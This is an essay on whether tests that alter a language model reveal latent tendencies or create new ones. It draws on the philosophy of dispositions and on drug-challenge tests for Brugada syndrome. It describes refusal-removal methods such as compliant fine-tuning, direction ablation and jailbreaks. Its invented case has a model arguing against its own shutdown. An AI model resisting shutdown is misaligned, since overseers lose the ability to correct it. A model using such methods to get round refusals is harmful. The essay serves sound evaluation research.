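# Does an eliciting intervention reveal a latent disposition or create a new one?

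## What is at issue when a modified model behaves badly?

An eliciting intervention is a change that a tester makes to an AI model, or to its input, to bring out behaviour that the model does not ordinarily show. Testers use such interventions on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If a model refuses every dangerous request, for example, a tester cannot learn from an ordinary test what the model could do for someone who found a way around the refusals. So the tester trains the model to refuse less and tests it again. Sometimes the altered model also behaves badly in ways that nobody asked for, and the tester has to decide whether the original model was already disposed to behave that way or the training created the disposition.

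In an invented case, a model refuses 97 of 100 requests that its developer disallows, and it never argues against shutdown in 1,000 conversations about being shut down. A tester then fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on 500 compliant answers to disallowed requests, none of them related to shutdown. Afterwards the model refuses 2 of the 100 requests, as the tester intended. It also argues against shutdown in 60 of 1,000 conversations about being shut down, which the tester did not intend.

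Chance does not explain the change. If the original model had argued against shutdown at the later rate of 6 percent, and the conversations were independent, the probability of seeing no instance in 1,000 conversations would have been 0.94 to the power of 1,000, or less than one in 10²⁶. But the original model could have had a much smaller tendency that went undetected. A model that argues against shutdown in 0.3 percent of conversations will still show no instance in 1,000 about one time in twenty.

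Three explanations fit the numbers. The tendency may have been latent: the original model already had it, and the refusal training hid it. The fine-tuning may have created it, because 500 examples of an assistant disregarding its developer's rules taught the model something broader than how to answer those 500 requests. Or it may be a side effect of altering the model at all, in which case the same amount of training on 500 harmless answers about cooking would have produced much the same result. A tendency that arises as a side effect is also "installed", since the original model lacked it, but it doesn't depend on the content of the training.

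Each of the three explanations has a difficulty. If the tendency to resist shutdown was latent, we need to explain how training the model to decline requests concealed it, since declining a request and accepting shutdown are different behaviours. If the compliant answers installed the tendency, we need to explain why training on disallowed requests affected a subject the answers never touched. And if the training merely disturbed the model, it is odd that the result was coherent arguments rather than muddle.

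A model's lack of bad behaviour before fine-tuning does not settle whether fine-tuning revealed a disposition or created one. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), models never or almost never showed two behaviours beforehand, and training a model on one increased the other only where earlier training had coupled the two. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that models with a deliberately planted behaviour, such as shutdown avoidance, learned sooner than control models to show it broadly. Two models can therefore behave alike before an intervention and respond to it differently. Fine-tuning may also change behaviour in unplanned ways. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies shifts that fine-tuning need not have aimed at, although such a shift may still depend on what the training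 data contained.

### How a model comes to refuse, and to stop refusing

A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which determine what text it produces for a given input. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pretraining from the later stage of post-training. In pretraining, developers train the model on a vast and varied body of data to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the base model, partly by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Developers usually use post-training to teach a model to refuse requests that their policies rule out. Anyone who has the weights can continue training the model after the developer has stopped.

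A helpful-only model is a version that a developer trains to answer every request. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes one that OpenAI made from GPT-4o. The developers filtered safety-related queries with refusals out of the post-training data, then trained the model against a reward for answering everything. That version never learned to refuse, whereas the model in the invented case learned to refuse and then had that training undone. The two histories support different inferences. A helpful-only model that never had refusal training is more like a separate model that shares some of the shipped model's training than an altered copy of it, so its behavior is evidence about the shipped model mainly because of that shared training.

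Developers make these versions to run tests that their ordinary models tend to refuse. Anthropic, for example, used a helpful-only version for automated chemical and biological tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes this version as one without any safeguards. Outside testers received versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

Tests of that sort measure capability, or what a model is able to do, whereas the shutdown case concerns propensity, or what a model tends to do. Nearly any language model can write a speech in which a machine pleads not to be switched off, since fiction is full of such speeches, but the tester wants to know whether the model produces one unprompted. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates the difference with a system that is very skilled at communication but has little tendency to manipulate.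 Such a system is less likely to succeed at a persuasion task, for reasons unrelated to its ability. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

A propensity is a kind of disposition, a property that consists in how something would behave under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. Philosophers have developed fairly detailed accounts of dispositions, and the meaning of "latent" here depends on them.

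The distinction affects how much we can infer about the original model from a result. Suppose a helpful-only model solves a hard chemistry problem, and the training that removed its refusals contained no chemistry. The knowledge must then have come from earlier training, and the ordinary model very probably has it too. The same inference is much less safe for a propensity. In the invented case, 500 examples were enough to turn a model that refused almost every disallowed request into one that refused almost none. If so little training can remove a tendency to refuse, it could perhaps also create a new tendency.

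System prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, can shift some propensities without any training. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses them to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3, then estimates the model's position on the scale from its answers. The prompts don't change the model's weights, but its answers still reflect the prompts' instructions, so a tester cannot directly infer the model's unprompted tendency from those answers.

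### Adding and removing a direction

Testers can also intervene in a model's activity while it runs. As the model processes text, each layer holds a long list of numbers for each piece of the text. This list is a vector h, an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space is a vector r of length one, and the dot product r·h measures how far h extends along r. Many researchers suspect particular directions correspond to particular concepts or kinds of behaviour.

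In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a direction by running chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaging the activations for each group, and subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one. They repeated this at different layers and text positions, then chose the candidate that best switched refusal both off and on while changing other behaviour least.

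To steer a model, a tester adds some amount of the direction to its activity:

h' = h + αr

The number α sets the strength. To project the direction out, the tester removes whatever part of the activity lies along it:

h' = h − r(r·h)

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), so that r·h = 2. Steering with α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), whose extent along r is 2 + 3 = 5. Projection gives (0.8, −0.6), whose extent along r is zero, as it would be for any h. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses both operations to check a refusal direction. Adding the direction should cause refusals, and removing it should stop them.

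Steering clearly shows that an intervention can create the behaviour that follows it. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Gemma 7B's activations, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Few people would conclude that the unaltered model had a latent disposition to refuse questions about yoga. The strength of the steering also matters, because strong enough steering makes any model incoherent. Wang and colleagues adjusted the strength of theirs so that no more than 10 percent of the answers became incoherent.

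Behavior that appears after projection may not have been latent in the model, even though projection only removes something. It removes the direction for every input, including those where the direction served another purpose, and the later layers then receive a kind of activity that training never prepared them for. A tester can also make the same removal permanent by editing the weights, which is called refusal ablation or, among hobbyists, "abliteration". Unlike fine-tuning on 500 compliant replies, this procedure uses no example answers, so the model can't pick up a habit of arguing about shutdown from them. However, it may not remove refusal cleanly. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds that they correspond to distinct directions and that some components of refusal survive ablation.

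### What an evaluator might be claiming

An evaluator who reports the 60 conversations could be making a claim about the modified model alone, namely that it argues against shutdown in about 6 percent of such conversations after this fine-tuning. The count directly supports that claim, and all three explanations are compatible with it. The claim is narrow but useful. For example, a developer that runs a helpful-only model internally is exposed to whatever that model does, wherever the behaviour came from.

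The evaluator could instead be making a claim about what others could turn the model into. The experiment supports this too, almost by definition, because the evaluator has just shown that someone with the weights and 500 suitable examples can produce a model that sometimes resists shutdown.

A claim about the model as shipped, by contrast, depends on which explanation is true. The claim is that the shipped model already has a tendency to argue against shutdown, which ordinary conditions conceal, and that users might encounter it under other conditions, such as an unusual prompt. If the fine-tuning created the tendency, the 60 conversations are no evidence that the shipped model has it.

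If anyone can make a model with public weights behave badly after an afternoon's work, I think it largely doesn't matter for malicious use whether the behaviour was latent. That changes only when the developer keeps the weights and controls all further training, because users then deal with the shipped model. The remedy also depends on whether the behaviour was latent. A latent tendency calls for changes to the original training, while one that fine-tuning creates calls for care over who may fine-tune the model and on what.

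OpenAI's worst-case study of its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, makes a claim about what others could do with the model, and that claim does not depend on whether a harmful disposition was already latent in it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall it, and, as Bengio and colleagues note, its safeguards are easier to remove. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticised the usual practice of reporting how often a model refuses unsafe prompts. They wrote that such tests have a "key flaw" because they examine only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify.

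The researchers therefore simulated an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. In one kind of training, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts, which brought refusals close to zero. In another, they tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity by giving it specialist training material and practice in using tools.

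The biology scores rose substantially, which Wallace and colleagues attribute partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater capability. On one free-response test, the released model had scored zero only because it refused, while the trained version scored above the human expert baseline. In cybersecurity, the released model had never refused the test tasks, and the extra training brought little improvement.

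A claim about the shipped model would require separating the ability that refusals had concealed from the ability that the new training added. Wallace and colleagues did not need to separate them because they were estimating the worst case, and a skill is as dangerous when an attacker adds it as when an attacker uncovers it. Their trained model remained less capable overall than OpenAI's o3, a closed model of the time. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the adversarial versions did not reach the "High" risk threshold in either domain, and the results contributed to the decision to release.

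In a study of this kind, a successful modification proves that the modification is possible, but a disappointing one shows only that the methods used fell short. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got further. The length of training also matters. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences against malicious fine-tuning on four open-weight models, continuing the same attack for three passes through the data. In all 72 defended runs the model ended up more harmful than at release, although one defence kept harmfulness low on one of the models. A claim about what others could turn a model into therefore has to state how much training it assumes.

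## What would it mean for the tendency to have been there already?

To say that a shipped model had a tendency before anyone altered it is to attribute a disposition that nobody has seen at work. Philosophers disagree about what makes such attributions true, and they mostly argue about glasses and wires, where intuitions are firmer than they are about software. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile, and the obvious account of its fragility is that it would break if someone struck it. The general form of this idea, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives it, is the simple conditional analysis:

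x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C.

C is the stimulus, such as a blow, and M is the manifestation, such as breaking. For a language model, C might be a conversation in which a user tells the model it will be shut down, and M might be the model arguing against the shutdown. If the analysis were correct, a tester could find out whether a model had the tendency by bringing about C and watching for M. But the analysis has counterexamples, and they resemble things that happen when people test models.

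The best-known counterexample is the electro-fink, which comes from the philosopher C. B. Martin. Suppose a wire is "live" if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Someone connects a dead wire to a device that detects an approaching conductor and instantly makes the wire live. The wire would now conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, so by the simple analysis it is already live. But it is dead, and it will stay dead as long as nothing touches it. The device can also run in reverse, making a live wire go dead on contact. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, remarks that a fast circuit-breaker does much the same.

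Fine-tuning can act as an electro-fink. A test might involve fine-tuning a model on compliant answers and then telling it about a shutdown. It may be true that the shipped model would argue against shutdown if someone ran this test, even if the fine-tuning created the whole tendency.

A glass in packing material is a counterexample of the opposite kind. It would not break if someone struck it, yet most of us would still call it fragile. The packing is a mask because it prevents the breaking without changing the glass. A separate filter that deletes some of a chatbot's outputs works in much the same way. When the developer removes the filter, users see text that the model was producing all along. People who describe the removal of refusals as "revealing" something presumably have a case like this in mind.

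Lewis also describes the Hater of Styrofoam, who comes and tears a styrofoam dish apart whenever he hears the distinctive sound of one being struck. The struck dish would end up broken, but not in the way that fragile things break. Handfield and Bird's *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* gives another example, an iron cooking pot with a grenade attached. These are mimics, which produce the expected behaviour by another route. A fine-tuned model might likewise have become contrary in general, arguing against closing a bank account or cancelling a picnic as readily as against its own shutdown. Its transcripts about shutdown could look just like those of a model with a specific tendency to resist being switched off.

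Whether the route matters depends on what the tester claims to have found. Lewis contrasts the dish with HIV, which (in his simplified account) disables the body's defences and lets other pathogens kill the victim. We still call HIV a lethal virus, because that concept doesn't specify how the victim dies. Similarly, the contrary model counts as "prone to write arguments against shutdown", but probably not as "prone to protect itself".

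### Lewis's revision, and weights that change

Lewis thought that the simple analysis could be repaired. His repair rests on the causal basis of a disposition, the property that joins with the stimulus to produce the response. In a glass this is something about its molecular structure. Slightly simplified, the revised analysis is:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if C occurred and x kept B for long enough, C and x's having B would together cause x to M.

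This account deals with finks. The wire attached to the electro-fink is dead because it lacks the basis for conducting until the device supplies it. A wire on the reversed device is live because it has the basis and would conduct if it kept that basis.

An intrinsic property belongs to the thing itself, and any exact duplicate would share it. Lewis defends the requirement that dispositions be intrinsic with the example of a sorcerer who is fond of one fragile glass and will make it unbreakable the instant anyone strikes it. The glass is a perfect duplicate of others from its production line, which are fragile, so it is fragile too. The disposition to protect the glass belongs to the sorcerer.

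Exact copies of language models are common. A developer can put the same weights on two machines and let a tester fine-tune one copy. Until the tester starts, the copies are identical, so it would be strange to say that only the tester's copy was disposed to argue against shutdown.

An ordinary conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so a shipped model keeps whatever basis it has for a disposition while someone talks to it. Fine-tuning changes the weights before the conversation begins. For the fine-tuned model's behaviour to count, under Lewis's condition, as evidence of what the shipped model was like, some property B of the original weights must have survived the training and caused the behaviour without help from anything the training added.

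Changing a model's weights does not necessarily erase everything that was there before. Lewis considers a version of his analysis on which the whole intrinsic character of the glass must stay the same during the test. He rejects it because a glass that stayed the same in every intrinsic respect could not bend or vibrate, and so could not break. Only the relevant property has to persist, and a short round of training may leave much of what a model has learned intact.

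Two of Lewis's cases show how the supposition could still be false. In one, a glass has a basis for fragility, B1, but a blow would make it lose B1 and gain a different basis, B2. The glass is fragile before the blow and would break if struck, yet the breaking would not be a manifestation of the fragility it had before. Similarly, a shipped model could have a slight tendency to resist shutdown, picked up from science fiction, say, and fine-tuning could replace it with a stronger tendency from another source. A tester who saw the behaviour rarely before fine-tuning and often afterwards would not have shown that the same tendency produced it both times.

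In the other case, the glass needs two properties to break and has only one. A blow would give it the second, and then it would break. The first property was there from the start and is among the causes of the breaking, but Lewis denies that the glass was fragile. He therefore requires B to be a complete cause as far as the thing's own properties are concerned. I think claims that a tendency was latent are most likely to go wrong in practice by mistaking a partial cause for a complete one. The original weights must contribute something to whatever a fine-tuned model does, since the model could not argue without the English it learned in pretraining. It is therefore much easier to show that the original model contributed to a behavior than that it already had the tendency.

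Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, gives a version of the condition that is easier to apply to training. The stimulus must not instil the causal basis, and it may remove the basis only to the extent that producing the response uses it up, as when a glass breaks. If a tester counts fine-tuning as part of the stimulus, the condition fails whenever the fine-tuning instils the basis. The tester cannot determine from the outputs alone whether it did.

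### Is refusal training a mask?

Lewis's revised analysis handles masks less well. The packed glass keeps its molecular structure throughout the blow and still does not break, so the analysis apparently implies that it is not disposed to break. Lewis suggests specifying the stimulus more fully. We define a poison as something that kills people who swallow it without its antidote, and we can define other dispositions the same way. He suspects that this approach and talk of masks differ only as "styles of book-keeping".

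The philosophers Choi and Gundersen apply the same strategy to all the counterexamples and conclude that the simple analysis was right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reply that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, but not disposed to break when struck. These are different dispositions, and the simple analysis gives the correct answer for each. Choi similarly says that the styrofoam dish really is disposed to break while the Hater is within earshot. By the same reasoning, a wire attached to an electro-fink is live.

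This reply makes a wire's dispositions depend on the equipment around it, which conflicts with the principle that exact duplicates have the same dispositions. Turyn's *On dispositional masks* adds that indefinitely many things could mask a disposition, so nobody could finish specifying the stimulus. The paper also points out that people ascribe dispositions perfectly well without doing so. Still, Choi and Gundersen's practice is a good one for testers, because it forces them to state the conditions under which the model is supposed to have the tendency.

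Those conditions are harder to state for a model that has had refusal training than for the glass. The glass without packing is the same glass in different surroundings, but the model without refusal training has different weights. The claim becomes that the shipped model would argue against shutdown if it were a somewhat different model. A claim of that form can easily be true without showing that the object has the disposition. For example, a steel bar would shatter on impact if it were made of glass, but that doesn't make the steel bar fragile.

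So it matters whether a mask can be intrinsic, meaning part of the thing whose disposition it blocks. Handfield and Bird argue that it cannot. Suppose that Lewis's sorcerer enchants the glass itself, giving it an internal property that would destroy its fragile structure at the first blow. They find it plausible that the enchanted glass is not fragile. They also compare two people who drink milk. Joon is lactose intolerant and adds lactase, the enzyme that breaks lactose down, to his milky drinks. The lactase is an antidote, and he is still lactose intolerant. Jim's body makes its own lactase, and nobody would say that he is also lactose intolerant but carries the antidote inside him.

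If they are right, a filter outside the model can mask a tendency, but refusal training removes it. A tester who trained the refusals away and concluded that the tendency had already been there would be making the same mistake as a surgeon who disabled Jim's lactase production and concluded that he had always been lactose intolerant.

Handfield and Bird allow one exception, which they take from Michael Fara. Someone who gets stomach aches from lemons may still be disposed to get them just after drinking milk, even though the milk inside him will prevent the next one. An operation that permanently improved his digestion would remove the disposition. Turyn gives drunkenness as another internal state that interferes with abilities a person still has. The exception might cover a system prompt that tells a model to refuse for one conversation. Refusal training is harder to include because it lasts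 as long as the weights do.

Whether the tendency was already there depends largely on which object we mean. Handfield and Bird describe a pile of uranium with boron rods that drop into it and stop the reaction if radiation gets too high. The pile alone is disposed to melt down, but the whole system of pile, rods and fail-safe mechanism is not. Could part of the shipped model likewise have the tendency, with the refusal training as a separate part?

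Some models do have such a part. Low-rank adaptation, a common method of fine-tuning, puts the changes in a small separate set of weights called an adapter, which a user can attach, detach or merge permanently into the rest. If a developer used an adapter to teach a model to refuse, the model without the adapter would be like the uranium without the rods. But merging the adapter makes essentially no difference to how the model behaves. If the tendency were masked before the merge and absent after it, then whether a model had the tendency would depend on how its weights were saved. Most models also have no adapter to detach, and the finding that different kinds of refusal correspond to different directions suggests that the part responsible for refusing may not be clearly separate from the rest of the model.

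Ashwell (2010), in *Superficial Dispositionalism*, argues that anyone who accepts masks and thinks standard dispositions such as fragility are intrinsic should also accept intrinsic masks. One of her examples is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. People can swallow it safely with the skin intact, but peeling it does not make it poisonous, because it already was.

Her argument concerns cases where something outside the object disables the mask. Suppose a sour fruit also contains a protein that makes sour things taste sweet. On Handfield and Bird's view, the fruit is not disposed to taste sour, because its own protein would prevent it. If the fruit is then placed near someone with a spray that stops the protein from reaching the taste buds, it would taste sour, and nothing inside it would prevent this any longer. The fruit therefore appears to have gained the disposition without changing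 at all. That would mean the disposition is not intrinsic, but the case against intrinsic masks assumes that dispositions are intrinsic.

For models, the equivalent of the spray is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its training would normally make it refuse, without changing its weights. When a jailbreak works on a released model, it is hard to maintain that refusal training had removed the disposition to comply, because the model is now complying with the same weights. We could say that the model only ever had a disposition to comply when jailbroken, but that is Choi and Gundersen's strategy again and has the same drawbacks.

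Anyone who accepts intrinsic masks faces what Handfield and Bird call the privileging problem. In their example, Saul understands addition but has a poor memory. Asked for 189 plus 277, he forgets to carry and answers 456 instead of 466. If his poor memory merely masks a disposition to answer correctly, he is disposed to answer 466. But he is also disposed to answer 456, since that is what he does. We then need a principled reason to say which of these dispositions shows the rule he is following.

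Saul could coherently have both. Lewis accepted that a thing can be disposed in two opposite ways at once, and *Desires and Dispositions* (Ashwell, 2009) uses this idea to explain how someone can want coffee for its taste and also want to refrain in order to sleep. The problem for language models is the number of candidate tendencies. Pretraining exposes a model to flattery, threats, sermons, recipes and confessions, and later training makes most of these rarer in its output. If all later training is a mask, then nearly every way of writing the model learned is a latent tendency of the released model, and we learn very little about resistance to shutdown by calling it "latent".

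I doubt that the word "mask" settles much here. Prediction depends on whether the weights already contained a sufficient basis for the behaviour, and whether refusals kept that basis from producing it. Both are easy to believe when a model answers a request it used to refuse, because the refusal is what stopped the answer. They are harder to believe when nobody requested the behaviour, as with the arguments against shutdown in the invented case.

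### A disposition to acquire a disposition

There may be other answers besides "latent" and "installed." An iron nail will not pick up pins by itself until someone rubs a magnet along it several times in the same direction, so the rubbing does not reveal magnetism that was already in the nail. But the same treatment does nothing for a copper nail, so the result also depends on the iron. Even before the rubbing, the iron had a disposition to acquire the disposition to attract pins, which copper lacks.

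The same could be true of a shipped model and resisting shutdown. The model would not argue against shutdown under any ordinary prompt, and no mask would be suppressing such arguments, but a modest amount of training on some other subject would make it produce them. Another model that behaved the same way beforehand might get the same training and still not argue against shutdown. The coupled and uncoupled models in *Behavioral Couplings* differed in roughly this way.

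The conditional analyses apply to this case if we treat the training as the stimulus and the new tendency as the manifestation. The basis is then whatever in the original weights makes the training have that effect. Training may alter this basis, but Schlosser's condition permits that, just as it permits a glass to lose its fragility as it breaks. Lewis's example of a glass with one of the two properties it needs to be fragile is also relevant. That glass was not fragile, but it was closer to being fragile than a glass with neither property.

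The weakness of this third answer is that it almost always applies. With enough training of the right sort, a developer can probably make any large model argue against shutdown, just as a factory can make almost any lump of metal pick up pins, if necessary by attaching a magnet to it. Anyone who claims that a model is disposed to acquire a tendency therefore has to specify what training would produce it, how much, and which comparable models would not respond. With those details, the claim is about the original model and is useful, particularly to a developer deciding whether to let customers fine-tune it. But it gives users of the unaltered model no reason to expect the behaviour.

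### Measuring one model at a time

The analyses so far treat "would M" as a matter of yes or no. That suits a glass better than a language model, which usually selects its words partly at random and may give different answers to the same question. The philosophers Manley and Wasserman propose instead that a thing is disposed to M when C if it would M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. This allows for degrees, since one glass can break in more of the cases than another. It also requires deciding which cases to count and how to weigh them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards as a serious difficulty. The same difficulty arises when choosing which prompts to include in a test.

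Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, apply the philosophy of dispositions directly to AI. They represent a disposition as a conditional probability:

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour, π is the features of the context that affect it, and θ is the properties of the system being tested. To measure the disposition, a tester holds the system fixed, varies the context, and records how the probability of the behaviour changes. The result is a curve, or a surface if several features vary. A single score is not enough to measure the disposition. Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark average to measuring the temperature of tea by dipping eight different objects in it, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, and reporting a temperature of 62.5 percent because five of them reacted.

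They distinguish capabilities from propensities by what the tester varies. A tester measures a capability by varying the difficulty of the task, such as the number of steps in a sum, and a propensity by varying the incentives in the situation. To measure how readily a model gives out disallowed advice, for example, they would vary how well the user justifies the request, how urgent the user's need appears, and whether the prompt suggests that someone is monitoring the conversation.

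The tester also has to say which system θ describes. A base model, the same model with a system prompt and safety filters, and a finished product with search tools are different systems with different dispositions. Voudouris and colleagues use the packed glass to show that someone who wants to know how fragile the glass is should be careful not to measure the glass and its box together. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* argues that existing tests of propensity often mix it up with capability or with refusal mechanisms.

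Fine-tuning and refusal ablation change θ. An unusual prompt changes only π, so the model's response is still a point on the shipped model's own curve. Voudouris and colleagues still criticize adversarial prompting because it samples a tiny region of possible contexts and cannot distinguish a tendency that appears only under contrived provocation from one that appears widely. Adding a system prompt can count as a change to either π or θ, depending on whether the tester has defined the system as including it.

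Let θ₀ be the shipped model and θ₁ the altered one. Tests on the altered model measure p(v | π, θ₁). Running more of them makes that estimate more precise but never yields a value of p(v | π, θ₀). Comparing the two models' curves is legitimate, and Voudouris and colleagues regard such comparability as part of what makes something a disposition. But the difference between the curves measures only the alteration's effect, which doesn't establish whether the alteration uncovered the tendency or added it.

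To get from one model to the other we need a further assumption that links them. The simplest is that the alteration removed refusals and did nothing else. Suppose that in context π, refusals block the behaviour in a fraction m(π) of the cases where it would otherwise occur. Then:

p(v | π, θ₀) = (1 − m(π)) × p(v | π, θ₁)

If the altered model argues against shutdown in 6 percent of conversations and refusals block 95 percent of those arguments, the shipped model should still argue against shutdown in 0.3 percent of conversations (0.05 × 6). A test of 1,000 conversations can miss behavior that rare. As Turyn stresses, a mask need not block everything. Bubble wrap, for example, may only make a glass less likely to break.

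But the equation is no use if the tester calculates m from the same two rates it is supposed to explain. Whenever the behaviour is rarer in the shipped model than in the altered one, some value of m between 0 and 1 makes the equation true. If the shipped model never shows the behaviour, m = 1 fits, even if the fine-tuning created the tendency from nothing. A low rate also doesn't show that something is blocking the behaviour. Turyn, following Choi, notes that when a fair coin lands heads, nothing has masked its disposition to land tails. Similarly, a model that argues against shutdown in 0.3 percent of conversations may just have a weak tendency to do so, which the fine-tuning then strengthened.

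Evidence for m therefore has to come from elsewhere, and it will usually involve θ. Voudouris and colleagues point out that one can measure a disposition without understanding the mechanism behind it, as engineers measured the strength of materials by loading them. This works only if the system stays the same. Once a tester has altered the weights, it matters what changed inside the model and what did not.

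Voudouris and colleagues suggest another way to study behaviour that a model never shows in permissible tests. Engineers estimate the load at which a beam would fail from how it behaves under safe loads. A tester could likewise vary the incentives in harmless situations that share a structure with the dangerous one, and extrapolate from the model's responses. For instance, a model's reaction to having a minor task cancelled might indicate something about its reaction to shutdown. The method doesn't alter the model, so θ stays fixed, but it needs a theory of which features the two situations share, and they acknowledge that no mature theory of this kind exists for AI systems.

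## When does a medical challenge test produce the sign it looks for in healthy people?

Doctors can use a challenge test to check for a condition that shows no sign on an ordinary day. They give the patient a drug, an electrical stimulus or a suspect food and watch for a particular response. The provocation is meant to bring out a condition the patient already has. But a strong enough provocation can produce the same response in people who don't have the condition, and doctors have been measuring how often that happens for more than forty years.

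A test's sensitivity is the proportion of people with the condition who test positive. Its specificity is the proportion of people without the condition who test negative, so a test with 97 percent specificity gives false positives in 3 percent of people without the condition. Patients usually want to know how likely they are to have the condition given their result. The positive predictive value is the proportion of people with positive results who have the condition, and the negative predictive value is the proportion of people with negative results who don't. Both depend on how common the condition is among the people tested. If the condition is rare enough, most positive results can be false even when the test has excellent sensitivity and specificity.

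### A drug that slows the heart's signal

Brugada syndrome is an inherited disorder of heart rhythm that can cause sudden death. Its diagnostic sign is the type 1 pattern on the electrocardiogram (ECG), the recording of the heart's electrical activity. In one or more leads over the right side of the heart, the stretch of the trace just after the main spike begins at least two millimetres too high and then slopes downwards. The pattern comes and goes, so a patient with the syndrome may have a normal ECG at an appointment. A doctor who suspects the syndrome may therefore inject a sodium channel blocker, such as ajmaline, and watch for the pattern to appear.

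An electrical signal spreads through heart muscle as sodium enters each cell through channels that the drug partly blocks. Wilde, Amin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Use, misuse, and pitfalls of the drug challenge test* that the pattern appears when the signal travels too slowly through the outflow tract of the right ventricle, where blood leaves for the lungs. People differ in how much slowing this region can tolerate. Rare variants of the sodium channel gene *SCN5A*, common genetic variants and scar tissue all reduce that tolerance. In someone whose tolerance is already low, the drug slows the signal enough to produce the pattern.

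Ajmaline slows conduction in healthy hearts too. Ensam, Scrocco and colleagues (2024), in *Type 1 Brugada Pattern May Be Provoked by Ajmaline*, gave the full dose to 100 healthy volunteers and found that the main spike of the ECG lengthened by 26 milliseconds on average. Martini, Testolina and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Provocable Brugada ECG Pattern in The Correct Risk Stratification*, point out that the outflow tract is among the last parts of a normal heart to activate, which may be why the delay shows up there.

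According to Wilde and colleagues, the test fundamentally measures how sensitive a person is to sodium channel blockade at a given moment. Sensitivity varies by degree, and doctors set a threshold to divide results into positive and negative. A positive result means that a particular dose of a particular drug pushed this person over the threshold. The heart is part of the cause and the drug is the rest, much as in Lewis's example of the glass that has one of the two properties it needs to break.

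The result therefore depends on the drug and the dose. In a comparison of similar patients in Canada and the United Kingdom, the odds of a positive result were about nine times as high with ajmaline as with procainamide, a weaker blocker. Ajmaline is not available in Canada, the United States or Japan, so the same person could test positive in London and negative in Toronto. Ajmaline doses above 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight produce more positives but also more wrong diagnoses, and Wilde and colleagues advise against them.

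Doctors also stop the infusion as soon as the pattern appears, partly because the drug can set off a dangerous arrhythmia. Tülümen, Kruska and colleagues (2025) report in *ECG Markers of Positive Drug Challenge With Ajmaline* that one of their 221 patients needed defibrillation during the test. Without this complication, the ECG usually returns to normal as the drug wears off, whereas some other challenge tests can have lasting effects on the patient.

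### From sufficient evidence to partial evidence

The test performed well in early studies. In 1997 the cardiologists Josep and Pedro Brugada reported that ajmaline and procainamide brought back the Brugada pattern in six patients whose ECGs had temporarily become normal. In a 2000 study, all 11 carriers of a harmful *SCN5A* variant tested positive, and all 8 relatives without it tested negative. All 34 other patients, whose pattern came and went by itself, also tested positive.

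Even so, the expert consensus statements of 2002 and 2005 did not accept a positive drug test as sufficient for a diagnosis, though the 2013 statement did. By 2016 the experts were again asking for further evidence, because other groups had meanwhile given ajmaline to people not suspected of having Brugada syndrome. The table adds Ensam and colleagues' results from volunteers to the figures that Wilde and colleagues and Martini and colleagues collected.

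| Group given ajmaline | People tested | Type 1 pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Screened healthy volunteers | 100 | 3 (3%) |
| Controls in studies of other rhythm disorders | 84 | 4 (5%) |
| People with an extra electrical pathway in the heart | 124 | 20 (16%) |
| People with a disease of the right ventricle's muscle (ARVC) | 106 | 17 (16%) |
| People with AV nodal re-entrant tachycardia, a generally benign rhythm disorder | 96 | 26 (27%) |

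The clearest evidence comes from the volunteers, who had no symptoms, no family history of sudden death, and normal ECGs and heart scans. Ensam and colleagues later gave the three who tested positive a portable recorder, which did not detect the pattern without the drug, and none of the three had a suspicious *SCN5A* variant. It is unlikely that all three had the syndrome anyway, because if it affects 1 person in 2,000, the probability of finding three or more cases among 100 people is about 1 in 50,000. But with only three positives, the true rate among such volunteers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.5 percent.

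The 27 percent is harder to interpret, because it could reflect either false positives or latent disease. Wilde and colleagues treat it as evidence that the test is nonspecific. Hasdemir and colleagues, who tested these patients, interpreted the positive results as latent disease and titled their 2015 report *High prevalence of concealed Brugada syndrome in patients with atrioventricular nodal reentrant tachycardia*.

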